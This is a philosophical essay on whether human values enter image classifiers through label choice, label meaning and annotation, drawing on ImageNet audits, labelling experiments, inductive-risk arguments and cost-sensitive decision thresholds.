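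Kirfel and Phillips (2022), in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, repeated and extended 12 of the original studies, on judgments about causes, freedom, happiness and other matters. In one study, a ship's captain has to throw his cargo overboard to stay afloat in a storm. If the cargo is his wife's art collection, people say he was forced to do it. If he knows that stowaways are hiding in the boxes, people are much less inclined to say he was forced, although the storm is the same. Kirfel and Phillips added versions in which the person breaks a norm unknowingly. For instance, the captain doesn't know that anyone is in the boxes.

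Across the studies, the effect depended largely on whether the person knew they were breaking a norm. Participants were also less likely to consider alternatives to the person's action when the person didn't know. This supports Knobe's idea that alternatives matter, but it also ties the effect more closely to agents, because a bad outcome alone isn't enough to produce it.

### From agents to animals and signs

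Nearly all the concepts in these experiments concern agents or what they bring about. People apply them to a chairman, a lieutenant or a professor, each of whom could have acted differently. The closest exception in Knobe's survey is a study of how people judge whether something is *natural*, a judgment they can also make about objects. None of the findings he describes is about recognising an animal or an artifact as a member of its kind.

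The explanations don't easily extend to ordinary recognition either. The explanation from defaults requires a scale, such as temperature or approval, and a position that people expect on it, but people don't expect an animal to be a narwhal to some particular degree. The explanation from ignorance requires someone who can know about a norm, and a narwhal can't know about norms.

Someone can think a parking rule is unjust and still recognize the sign as a parking sign, even though people put the sign up and it expresses a norm. Suppose a visitor finds that every space outside a hospital is for residents, and that the council foresaw that patients' families would have nowhere to park and didn't care. She thinks the rule is unjust, so she will probably say that the council shut the families out intentionally. If the same rule had happened to leave the families more room, she would be less likely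 to say that the council made room for them intentionally. Her moral view affects what she thinks of the council, but she has no reason in either case to doubt that the sign is a parking sign.

Moral views may still sometimes affect how people sort objects into kinds. Someone angry enough might misread a faded plate, for example. But that would be a different effect, and the experiments with the chairman aren't evidence for it.

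### Slight feelings about everyday objects

On the response reading, the claim is only that recognising anything brings some positive or negative feeling with it. This doesn't require an agent or a norm, and it could be true of whales, signs and coffee mugs.

Psychologists studying how emotion affects vision had mostly used objects that people feel strongly about, such as guns and roses. Lebrecht and colleagues (2012), in *Micro-valences*, proposed that everyday objects have valence too, but so slight that people rarely notice it. They also proposed that this valence is part of how people perceive an object, so a person finds a mug very slightly pleasant or unpleasant in the act of seeing it, not afterward.

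Their paper is a perspective article, a format in which researchers argue for an idea, so it is a better reason to test the proposal than to accept it. Testing it is difficult because someone asked to rate a stapler for pleasantness will usually give a number, even though she may have felt nothing about the stapler until then.

In a later preprint, 149 participants judged 120 images of objects for similarity and valence. Their judgments can be used to check whether objects that people feel alike about also seem alike to them. If they do, valence may help organise how people think about objects. But a person comparing a teddy bear with a birthday cake may simply notice that both are nice and count that as a similarity. It wouldn't follow that she has a feeling every time she recognises a cake.

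The researchers also compared the participants' judgments with the layers of a neural network, the successive stages of its calculation. A layer represents two images as similar if they produce similar activity there, and researchers can check whether people's judgments follow the same pattern. A match with valence would suggest that something in the images correlates with how people feel about the objects, but it wouldn't show that the network has feelings. Mouldy bread differs from fresh bread in colour and texture, so a network that separates them by colour will also partly separate the unpleasant from the pleasant. Whether networks trained to recognise objects can predict human feelings is a separate question.

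Even if Lebrecht and colleagues are right that nobody ever recognises anything without some slight feeling, this wouldn't make recognition a moral judgment. A toothache is very unpleasant but not morally wrong. Revenge can delight someone who knows that it is wrong. A person may hate the smell of hospitals and still think that building them is among the best things a government can do.

A moral judgment also needs support in a way that a feeling doesn't. If the visitor says that the parking rule is unjust, her passenger can ask why, and if she has no answer, he may reasonably doubt that she is right. If she says that she doesn't much like the brown of the post, she needs no reason, and she isn't accusing anyone.

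The patients in Young's study had very weak emotional reactions, yet the difference between harm and help affected their judgments about the chairman as much as anyone's. So the strength of people's feelings probably isn't what makes them call the harm intentional. This gives some reason to think that moral considerations can affect how a person applies a concept even when the person feels little. Presumably an object can also give someone a faint feeling without involving any moral consideration.

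### Moral words on a screen

Other researchers have tested whether people see moral things more easily. In *The moral pop-out effect*, Gantman and Van Bavel (2014) showed people strings of letters for a fraction of a second and asked whether each was a word. People recognised words connected with morality more often than other words. Gantman and Van Bavel concluded that moral content makes a word more likely to reach awareness. If they are right, moral concerns affect recognition while a person is still working out what is on the screen.

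Firestone and Scholl (2015) offered a simpler explanation in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas?*. The moral words were related to each other, whereas the comparison words had little in common. Reading a word makes related words easier to recognise, as when "doctor" helps people recognise "nurse", so a list of words on any single subject has an advantage. Firestone and Scholl replaced the moral words with words for clothing and got the same result, although there is no reason to think that people are specially attuned to clothing.

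This shows that the original result is what one would expect even if morality made no difference, because any set of related words would produce it. Morality might still make a difference, but to test that, an experiment would have to compare moral words with other words that are just as closely related to each other.

Gantman and colleagues (2020), in *The time course of moral perception*, repeated the task while recording electrical activity in the brain. People again recognised the moral words more often. Brain activity differed between words and strings that weren't words about 200 milliseconds after they appeared, and between moral words and the others about 100 milliseconds later. The researchers could not explain this second difference by how emotionally arousing the words were. The timing suggests that moral content matters only after some initial processing of the word. But a list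 of clothing words might produce a similar difference at a similar time, so the timing doesn't settle the dispute with Firestone and Scholl.

Even if Gantman and Van Bavel are right, their finding is a problem for the view that all recognition is moral. They found that moral words have an advantage over other words, so they needed a comparison list, and "narwhal" would have gone on it. A defender of the view could reply that the words on that list are also moral, only less so, but the experiment gives no evidence of this.

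## Label lists and the people who apply them

Human values could reach a classifier through the choice of labels, their meanings, or the way annotators apply them. ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures introduced in 2009, is a good place to look for all three because many image classifiers have been trained on it and several groups have checked its labels.

### Where ImageNet got its categories

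ImageNet's builders took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms such as *car* and *auto* into a set, treats each set as one concept, and puts narrower concepts under broader ones, so *coffee table* comes under *table*.

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports that the builders next collected pictures for each concept through search engines, which at the time relied mostly on captions and tags. Only about 10% of the results were right. The builders then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. Each worker saw one concept with its WordNet definition and clicked on every picture that contained the concept. According to the paper, over 50,000 workers took part, with more than 160 million pictures to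 check.

The person on the boat sees an animal and has to work out what it is. The workers were given a word and only had to decide whether it fitted the picture, and they were inclined to say yes. Their values could affect which pictures they accepted, but not which categories existed.

The builders also didn't have to care about a thing to give it a category, since a noun could be included simply because it was in WordNet. They sometimes dropped categories for practical reasons. For ImageNet's 2011 competition, they removed some that didn't suit object detection, including categories of plants.

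### The audit of person categories

ImageNet took its categories from the dictionary WordNet, including some of its insults. In 2009 ImageNet's builders left out every concept that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive or derogatory, but many insults had no such mark. Ten years later the full collection still had 2,832 categories of person. Yang and colleagues, who include some of ImageNet's creators, applied two filters to these categories.

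First, twelve graduate students flagged every category that seemed unsafe. These were either offensive in themselves, such as slurs, or "sensitive", meaning they could cause offence if applied inappropriately. Online workers then rated the remaining categories from 1 to 5 for how easy they were to picture. Yang and colleagues recommended training only on categories with an average rating of at least 4.

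| Stage | Categories removed | Categories left | Pictures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| After removing unsafe categories | 1,593 | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| After removing those that are hard to picture | 1,081 | 158 | 133,697 |

The 1,593 categories are the offensive and sensitive ones together. Prabhu and Birhane (2020) call them "non-imageable" in *Large Datasets*, but that term describes the 1,081 categories that failed the second filter, such as *hobbyist* and *job candidate*. A web post by Yang and colleagues reports ratings for the 2,394 categories that were safe or sensitive. The other 438 must have been offensive, which leaves 1,155 of the 1,593 as sensitive.

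So the 1,593 categories include some with no moral judgment in their meaning. *Orphan*, *theist* and *Zen Buddhist* were among the sensitive ones, but calling someone an orphan doesn't imply anything good or bad about her. A program that guesses from photographs who is an orphan could still hurt people. That is a moral objection to a use of the label, and someone could share it while thinking that *orphan* is purely descriptive.

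The 438 offensive categories, about 15% of the person categories, are better evidence for the content reading because they include slurs and negative descriptions such as *racist*. The share of evaluative categories could be higher, since a filter for offence would not flag a positive word like *hero*.

The second filter had its own problems. *Daughter* got a perfect score of 5, probably because people with daughters find them easy to picture, but nothing in a photograph shows that a woman is someone's daughter. Yang and colleagues also doubted some of the 158 categories they kept. They wondered whether *bridegroom* was full of cultural assumptions, and noticed that most pictures for *mother* showed women holding children.

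They also trained a neural network on 143 of the safe categories, and its high score on one of them was misleading. The network was right about 56% of the time overall but 89% of the time for *ancient*, which WordNet defines as a person who lived in ancient times. Search engines had returned pictures of ancient artifacts, some with no people in them, and workers had accepted these pictures. The network had therefore learned to recognise pictures of old objects. It hadn't learned even the descriptive meaning of the category, so the inheritance argument can't assume that a program trained on a human category's label learns everything in the concept.

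ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 person categories from the full collection, leaving 130, slightly fewer than the audit recommended keeping. The 1,000 categories used in its annual competition did not change. Much of the research on ImageNet uses only these 1,000. Only three of them describe people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so a classifier trained on them could not have labeled anyone a racist.

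### Labelling as a political act

Many people first heard about the person categories in September 2019 from the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen. *Excavating AI* describes a picture of a child in sunglasses with the label "failure, loser", and one of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane with the label "snob". There were separate categories for assistant and associate professors, though a person's face doesn't show their academic rank. Crawford and Paglen also trained a classifier on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where people could upload a photograph and see how it was labeled.

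Crawford and Paglen argue that "every layer of a given training set's architecture is infused with politics". The layers are the overall scheme of categories, the individual categories and the labelled pictures. The scheme can exclude people, as when ImageNet divides adult bodies into male and female only. A category can rest on a doubtful theory, as the five races in one collection of faces do. And someone has to apply the labels to pictures, which can mean deciding that a particular woman is a snob. They conclude that training data has no neutral starting point, so deleting the offensive words won't fix it.

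They are probably right that these are political decisions, if that means that some people make them on behalf of others, who have to live with the results. But a decision can be political in this sense even if the label has no evaluative meaning. One of their examples is the apartheid government of South Africa, which sorted the whole population into four racial categories. This would have been just as unjust, and done the same harm, if officials had used neutral words or numbers for the categories.

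Crawford and Paglen also place nouns on a scale from the descriptive to the judgmental, a distinction that the content reading rules out. They say that a category like *apple* might seem reasonably uncontroversial. Somebody still had to decide to include apples and choose the pictures, but that supports only the selection reading, and it's hard to see who would object in the case of apples. Their argument is much more convincing for *loser*, because applying that label already involves judging a person.

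*Excavating “Excavating AI”* (2020) raises a different objection, that *Excavating AI* treats very different collections as the same kind of thing. They differ in origin, purpose, and whether the people in the pictures consented. One has photographs of ten Japanese models making facial expressions for researchers, while ImageNet's builders took pictures from the web without asking. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, since ImageNet's worst labels show little about a small collection made in a laboratory. But any labelled collection needs categories and somebody to apply them, so the argument about layers doesn't depend on ImageNet being typical.

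Prabhu and Birhane are more concerned with how categories spread. People who adopt an existing scheme inherit its assumptions, and over time they forget the moral and political reasoning behind a category. Other image collections besides ImageNet also relied on WordNet. Prabhu and Birhane found that one released by the company Tencent contained at least 315 of the 1,593 unsafe categories, including *bad person* and *mamma's boy*. Another, with 80 million tiny pictures, had racial slurs among its labels, and its curators withdrew it after press reports about an early version of their paper.

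These cases show that an evaluative label can get into a collection even if nobody who built the collection made the evaluation. Tencent's engineers could copy a list that included "bad person" without thinking that anyone was a bad person. The label keeps its ordinary English meaning, so the category is still evaluative, but copying it is not a moral judgment.

According to The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the clean-up that ImageNet's team announced, but questioned how far "technical de-biasing" could resolve the deeper issues. No clean-up could be enough if every label had the faults of *bad person*, so the labels that nobody had complained about are worth checking.

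### Eagles, ferrets and tuskers

Wild animals account for 269 of the 1,000 categories in the smaller ImageNet list. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 wildlife experts to check these categories and 13,450 of the pictures in them.

The choice of animals reflects human interests. There are about 60 species of eagle, but only the bald eagle, the national bird of the United States, has a category. Of the 25 categories that each cover a single bird species, 60% are for birds found in the United States, which has only 8.4% of the world's bird species. Mammals have 93 categories and insects 27, although known insect species outnumber known mammal species by more than 150 to one.

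This supports the selection reading, and the choices may affect people elsewhere who want to identify their local birds. But a worker who accepted a picture of a bald eagle wasn't praising the bird or the country. A list from Kenya would probably have had other eagles on it, and *bald eagle* would still have meant the same thing.

The experts also found that 12.3% of the pictures had the wrong label. The error rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles. The worst category was *black-footed ferret*, an endangered species, where 48 of the 50 pictures were wrong, almost all of them showing pet ferrets. *Kit fox* is the name of a species, but people also call any young fox a kit, and 92% of the pictures in that category were wrong because they showed the young of other species. Many of the supposed leaf beetles were other beetles sitting on leaves.

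These mistakes have ordinary explanations. The workers weren't experts, the photographers who wrote the captions may not have been either, and pet ferrets are much easier to photograph than endangered ones. Nothing suggests that the workers accepted photos of the wrong ferret because they approved of it.

Nearly 62% of the pictures in the categories for five kinds of fish include people, often holding the fish out of the water, and some pictures of hartebeest show dead animals with the hunters who shot them. A classifier could learn to treat a pair of hands as evidence of a tench. But the hands don't amount to a view about fishing, because a proud angler and a campaigner against angling could both supply such a picture.

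Some categories had unclear boundaries. *Tusker*, meaning an elephant with long tusks, overlaps with *African elephant* because most tuskers are African elephants. One of the experts explained that a katydid may or may not count as a *cricket*, depending on where people draw the boundary. They have to choose, much as they do with *fish*, but neither choice is a moral judgment.

Luccioni and Rolnick think their findings probably apply to other kinds of data too, and that they could measure the problem in animals because the classification of species is fairly objective. An error rate requires a right answer to compare the labels with. Experts can agree that a picture of a ferret is mislabeled, but they couldn't produce a comparable error rate for pictures of "bad people". Even a philosopher who believes there are objective facts about who is bad wouldn't expect to find them in a photograph.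 So Crawford and Paglen's argument about the choice of categories applies to animals, but their best examples depend on words with a kind of meaning that *ferret* doesn't have.

### Classifiers that need a value to give an answer

For some labels, the right answer seems to depend on a person's values, and builders can make those values an explicit input. In *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values* (2022), Bang, Yu and colleagues trained classifiers that take in a comment and a statement of a value. The correct label for a remark that stereotypes women's roles is *sexist* if the stated value is that men and women are equally capable of any role, and *non-sexist* if it is that biology makes certain roles more appropriate for women. A third label applies when the value has nothing to do with the remark. The best classifier was right 74% of the time, compared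 with about 34% for random guessing.

Bang and colleagues chose the correct answers to fit the stated values, so the results don't show that sexism is relative to what people value. A critic could reply that the second value is itself sexist and that the remark is sexist whatever anyone thinks. Still, the experiment makes it easier to see that annotators' values affect the answers of an ordinary classifier of sexist comments, even if nobody writes those values down. As Bang and colleagues point out, such a classifier learns a fixed set of definitions from its labels.

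Building a whale classifier this way would make no sense, because no stated value could make *narwhal* the correct label for a beluga.

### Judging facts and judging violations

Engineers who want a program to enforce a rule may try to keep facts and norms apart. Annotators label only the facts, and the engineers apply the rule afterwards. If an apartment building doesn't allow large dogs, it seems enough to ask people which dogs are large. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly which dogs break the rule. They invented four codes, each with three features, any one of which was enough for a violation:

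| Code | Features that break it |
|---|---|
| Clothes at an office or school | a lot of bare skin; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | high sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Comments in an online forum | negative remarks about race, religion, gender or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

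There were 2,000 pictures or comments for each code. For each item, 20 people who hadn't been told about any rule said whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted a violation whenever a person said at least one feature was present. Another 20 people read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked which features were present. Since the rule depends entirely on the features, the two methods should give the same results.

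People who judged directly whether an item broke the rule found fewer violations than the factual group's descriptions implied. The typical difference for an item was about 10 percentage points for clothes and comments, and about 20 for meals and dogs. A difference of 20 points could mean that 12 of the 20 people in the factual group described a dog in a way that broke the rule, but only 8 of the 20 in the other group said it broke the rule.

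The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments, with clothes and dogs in between. The figure for comments is weak evidence by itself, because a test with the usual threshold can flag up to 5% of items by chance. But the average difference across all 2,000 comments was also significant, and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Part of the gap might come from the way the researchers counted. A person who answers three questions has three chances to say yes by mistake. If she does so 5% of the time on each, she will report a violation for about 14% of the items that have none of the features. But this can't be the whole explanation, because for 11 of the 12 features, people were also less likely to report the feature itself when they were judging the rule.

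Alternatively, the rule may have clarified what the words meant, since a dog can be large for an apartment without being large for a farm. So the researchers told a third group about the setting and asked them only the factual questions. For instance, they considered whether a dog would be out of place in a small indoor space. Their answers still differed from those of the people who judged the rule. For meals and dogs, their answers didn't differ significantly on average from those of the people who knew nothing about the setting. The order in which people judged the violation and the features made no significant difference, and neither did asking about complying with the rule instead of breaking it.

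Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt in close cases, perhaps because wrongly finding a violation can harm someone. They conclude that normative judgment is a "holistic process" and that people don't simply establish the facts and then apply the rule. This supports the application reading of ordinary descriptive words better than the story of the chairman does, because *large* doesn't describe anyone's attitude, yet people seem less willing to call a dog large when its home depends on the answer.

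But the experiment also supports separating fact from norm. The factual group described the dogs without knowing about any rule, and their descriptions differed from the other group's verdicts. If calling a dog large included a verdict on whether it belonged in the building, the two groups should have agreed. A defender of the content reading could say that the factual group was making some other value judgment about the dogs, but would then have to explain what it was.

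The norms in the experiment weren't clearly moral either. Someone can judge that a plate of fried chicken breaks a school's code while thinking the code is silly. And some of the "facts" seem partly evaluative. *Obscene*, for example, is at least as much like the evaluative word *lewd* as the descriptive word *large*. So the study doesn't compare pure description with moral judgment, and the size of the gap doesn't measure how far apart the two are.

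The difference also appeared mostly where the facts were open to dispute. Among meals whose features people had disagreed about, the share with significantly different labels rose to 63%. The researchers had picked items that arguably had at least one of the features, so there were probably more borderline cases than usual. They also never asked whether the animal in the picture was a dog. A traffic warden may hesitate to say that a wheel is over the line if the driver will be fined, but the fine gives her no reason to hesitate over whether the plate on the post is a parking sign.

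Balagopalan and colleagues then trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments of violation. Those trained on factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. Corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels, or discarding at least half of the data, would have reduced accuracy by about as much. For comments, switching to labels from direct judgments improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with only 2.1% from switching to a larger model.

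This is a warning to engineers about using factual labels to enforce rules. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that the practice is standard, but concede that companies disclose too little for anyone to prove it. The participants all lived in the United States or Canada and worked on the same online platform, so people elsewhere might be more or less lenient.

The result is also a problem for the inheritance argument. If people's norms came with every label they supplied, the classifiers trained on factual labels should have learned to be lenient in close cases. Instead they were too strict, because the people who supplied those labels had answered a factual question rather than a normative one. What a classifier learns from its annotators seems to depend a great deal on what they were asked.

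### Captions instead of lists

Many newer image models learn without a fixed list of labels. Their builders collect pictures from the web with the text people posted alongside them, then train the model to score a picture higher with its own text than with another picture's text. A user can then type in any labels, and the model picks the one that best fits a picture.

ImageNet depended on captions too, since search engines used them to find the pictures, but workers then threw out most of the results. The workers answered only whether a picture contained a certain thing. Caption writers have no set question to answer, so someone who photographs a narwhal might write "Narwhal off Baffin Island" or "People are still killing these beautiful animals", and both are useful for training.

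Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, hold that every text, even one that only aims to report facts, projects a perspective on the world. If they are right, captions do too. But a perspective needn't be a moral one. Their review treats morals and values as only one of 15 related concepts, and they note that a person can express an opinion without positive or negative sentiment, as in "Bin Laden is hiding in Pakistan". Similarly, the caption "Narwhal off Baffin Island" reflects a decision to mention the place and not the hunters, but it contains no evaluation.

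Evaluative words enter a classifier more directly through captions than through label lists. ImageNet's categories were all nouns, so *beautiful* could not be one of its labels. A program trained on captions can learn to match pictures of narwhals with *beautiful* as well as with *narwhal*. People have the same kind of association with *sunny*. If a user offers the program only *narwhal* and *beluga*, the user is still asking which animal the picture shows.

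The same user could upload a photograph of her neighbour and give the program *good person* and *bad person* as labels. In the simplest arrangement, it will pick one of them, even if no annotator judged anyone to be either. The ImageNet team could delete *bad person* from a list made in advance, but here the user writes the list when she uses the program.

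## The cost of a wrong label

A wrong label can do harm even if the word itself doesn't praise or condemn anything. If a fishing crew wrongly decides that there are no narwhals nearby, one may drown in the net. The crew can never be certain what is in the water, so they have to decide how certain they need to be. Philosophers discuss such decisions as problems of *inductive risk*, the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. If values ought to affect these decisions, the application reading is true of careful people as well as biased ones.

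### How strong is strong enough

The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but the best-known argument is older. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, wanted to show that scientists make ethical judgments as part of doing science. He found the usual arguments for this weak. People pointed out, for example, that scientists' values influence which problems they choose, but an opponent can answer that choosing a problem comes before the scientific work. His own argument goes roughly like this:

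1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make ethical judgments.

Rudner's examples came from factories. People should want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but much weaker evidence is enough to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

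Rudner was writing about science, but "That is a narwhal" also goes beyond the evidence. The person on the boat might settle for a glimpse of a tusk if she is only writing a postcard, but want a second look before she radios a ship to change course.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise. Suppose a scientist tests a sample of polio vaccine and has to say whether the batch is free from active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The doctor should demand more certainty than the vet, so if the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, her answer may be wrong for one of them. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it would be too strict for the monkey. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each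 decide what to do.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.98 has still accepted a hypothesis, the hypothesis that the probability is 0.98. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but he considered the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that textbooks state the laws of electrodynamics without attaching probabilities to them.

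Jeffrey seems right that a person can be fairly confident of something without first accepting a theory about how confident to be. But a scientist who writes a report has to put a number in it, and other people will act on that number. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that Rudner's critics had a point, but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

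### Three counts of the same tumours

Jeffrey's division of labour also requires that judgments about harm not affect the probability itself. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that they often do, and her main example closely resembles labelling pictures.

In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a pollutant, for two years. Pathologists have classified the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and at the paper industry's request in 1990. They counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed about how to classify some of the abnormalities, so they decided by majority vote.

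A pathologist who calls every doubtful slide harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is, which may lead to weak regulation and harm the public. Calling every doubtful slide cancerous may impose unnecessary costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists couldn't fully solve the problem, because the higher doses left other damage they could recognise under the microscope. Douglas thinks they therefore had to consider which mistake would be worse. Anyone who later calculates a probability from the slides relies on these judgments, and the people who use that probability may never hear about them.

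The same could happen when an annotator has to label a dim grey shape as either *narwhal* or *beluga*. But she is unlikely to know what the label is for, so she probably couldn't weigh the consequences even if she wanted to.

Douglas limits how values may influence a judgment. She accepts Hempel's point that a value judgment is no evidence for or against a hypothesis. A pathologist who sees no tumour because his client would prefer none gives values a *direct* role, which Douglas rejects. She defends an *indirect* role, in which values only help to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable.

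The driver gives her values a direct role if she takes a faded plate for an old advertisement because she has already parked under it. Their role would be indirect if she thought, "It's probably an advertisement, but if it's a sign, I may be taking a space that somebody in a wheelchair needs", and moved the car. Her concern for other people gives her a reason to move, but it doesn't make the plate any more likely to be a sign.

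### A rule for when to use the label

Engineers have turned the same idea into a formula. Suppose a classifier gives a probability *p* that there is a narwhal in a picture. A false alarm, or false positive, costs C_FP, and a miss, or false negative, costs C_FN. Right answers cost nothing. If the program uses the label, it will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it doesn't use the label, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Using the label is cheaper when

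(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN.

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives this threshold in a slightly more general form that also allows right answers to have costs or benefits. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

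The figures in the following table are invented. In each case the probability that the label is correct is 0.3.

| System | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Expected cost of using the label | Expected cost of not using it | Uses the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing monitor looking for narwhals | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Photo sorter looking for narwhals | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | No |
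| Self-parking car looking for parking signs | $10 | $40 | 0.2 | $7 | $12 | Yes |
| Survey car mapping parking signs | $30 | $20 | 0.6 | $21 | $6 | No |

For the fishing monitor, a false alarm means a needless detour, and a miss may mean a dead narwhal. A mistake by the photo sorter only puts a picture in the wrong album. The self-parking car wastes ten dollars' worth of its owner's time if it mistakes an advertisement for a sign and drives on, but it risks a forty-dollar fine if it ignores a real sign. For the survey car, a false alarm is more expensive than a miss, because the city sends an inspector to every sign on the map.

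The monitor reports a narwhal although there probably isn't one. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example, in which a bank rationally refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

These costs needn't be moral. The owner of the self-parking car may care only about her money. If she also cares about people in wheelchairs who might need the space, she could add $150 to the cost of a miss, and the threshold would fall from 0.2 to 10/200, or 0.05. The car would then drive on if a plate had a 0.1 probability of being a sign, where before it would have parked. Her concern for other people enters the formula in the same way as the fine, so one can't tell from the threshold alone whether anyone made a moral judgment.

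The formula might also explain why people were reluctant to say that a dog was large when its home depended on the answer. If they thought wrongly accusing an owner was twice as bad as overlooking a violation, they would find a violation only when its probability was more than two-thirds. This would make no difference in clear cases.

The monitor and the photo sorter could be the same network, giving the same output of 0.3, with different thresholds. Changing the threshold doesn't change which animals are narwhals. If the animal turns out to be a beluga, the monitor has raised a false alarm, even if raising it was sensible. Its builders could not count false alarms and misses if the meaning of *narwhal* depended on the threshold.

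### Training that treats every mistake alike

According to Ling and Sheng, most classification methods implicitly assume that all mistakes are equally bad, so builders who never consider the question usually adopt that assumption by default. The classifier then reports the most probable label, which with two labels means using a threshold of 0.5.

The common loss function described earlier similarly depends only on the share that the program gives to the annotator's label. Suppose that for a picture of a narwhal, a program gives 0.6 to *narwhal* and the other 0.4 to *beluga*. The loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If the 0.4 had gone to *parking sign*, the loss would have been the same, although most people would find that mistake much stranger.

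A network trained this way may still produce accurate probabilities, in which case its builders can later weight each kind of error as they like. But if they report only the top label, they treat a drowned narwhal as no worse than a needless detour, which is a choice about how much each error matters, even if nobody intended it.

Weighting all errors equally is especially unhelpful when the thing people are looking for is rare. If ten pictures in a thousand contain narwhals, a program that never reports a narwhal is right 99% of the time but useless to the fishing crew.

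The simpler of two common remedies is to change the threshold without retraining the network, and the software library scikit-learn includes a tool for this. The other is to change the balance of the training examples. For the fishing monitor, a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the builders could keep every picture with a narwhal and only one in nine of the rest. In theory, a program trained on the new collection with a threshold of 0.5 will make the same decisions as one trained on the old collection with a threshold of 0.1. Elkan proved the general rule for this but found that rebalancing has little effect on two standard kinds of classifier. For those, he recommends training on the original examples and then using the resulting probabilities to make decisions, weighing the two kinds of error by how bad they are.

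### Google Photos and the gorilla label

In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures automatically, had put photographs of him and a friend, both Black, into an album called "Gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. When *Wired* magazine tested the app in 2018, searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys found nothing, even in a collection that contained pictures of them. In 2023, eight years after Alciné's discovery, *The New York Times* found that the app still couldn't find gorillas.

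Almost anyone would say that mistaking a man for a gorilla is far worse than mistaking a narwhal for a beluga, but a program that counts every confusion alike treats the two errors as equal. The app evidently had no safeguard that reflected the difference. Another problem was the training collection, which former Google employees told *The New York Times* had contained too few pictures of Black people. A stricter threshold might still have prevented the insult. If the builders had counted a false alarm as 999 times worse than a miss, the app would have used the label "gorilla" only when its probability was above 0.999. But this works only if the probabilities are reliable, and a network trained on too few pictures of some people may assign a very high probability to the wrong label for them.

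By removing the label, Google in effect set the threshold at 1, which is the value the formula gives when a miss does no harm. People with zoo photographs lost a convenience, but Google apparently thought this was a minor loss if it ruled out the mistake.

*Gorilla* is as descriptive as *narwhal*. Applying it to Black people was so insulting because racists have long compared them to apes. A zookeeper who uses the word for her animals isn't insulting anyone. As with *orphan*, the moral objection is to a particular use of the word, not its meaning.

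### Whether the builders have to choose

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that builders of two-category classifiers have to judge how bad each kind of mistake is while they are constructing the program. They therefore can't leave these judgments to the program's users, the way Jeffrey wanted scientists to. In Karaca's example, a bank uses a classifier to decide who gets a loan. Lending to someone who won't repay is the worse mistake if the bank cares most about security, but turning away a good customer is worse if it is keen to take risks. Training on the same records with different weights for the two mistakes produces different classifiers, and the records can't determine which weights are right.

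Karaca agrees with Jeffrey on one point: social values are needed to decide whether a finished classifier is accurate enough to use, but not to measure how often its answers match the correct labels in a set of test examples.

His argument is strongest for programs whose builders decide during training how much each kind of error matters. If they instead train a whale classifier to produce probabilities, they could sell it to both a fishing fleet and a photo company and let each set its own threshold. Builders who supply only the top label make that choice for their customers. Letting customers set the threshold would be close to what Jeffrey had in mind, but it would fail if the probabilities were inaccurate, or if the annotators had already given all the doubtful pictures the same label, as Douglas's pathologists might have done.

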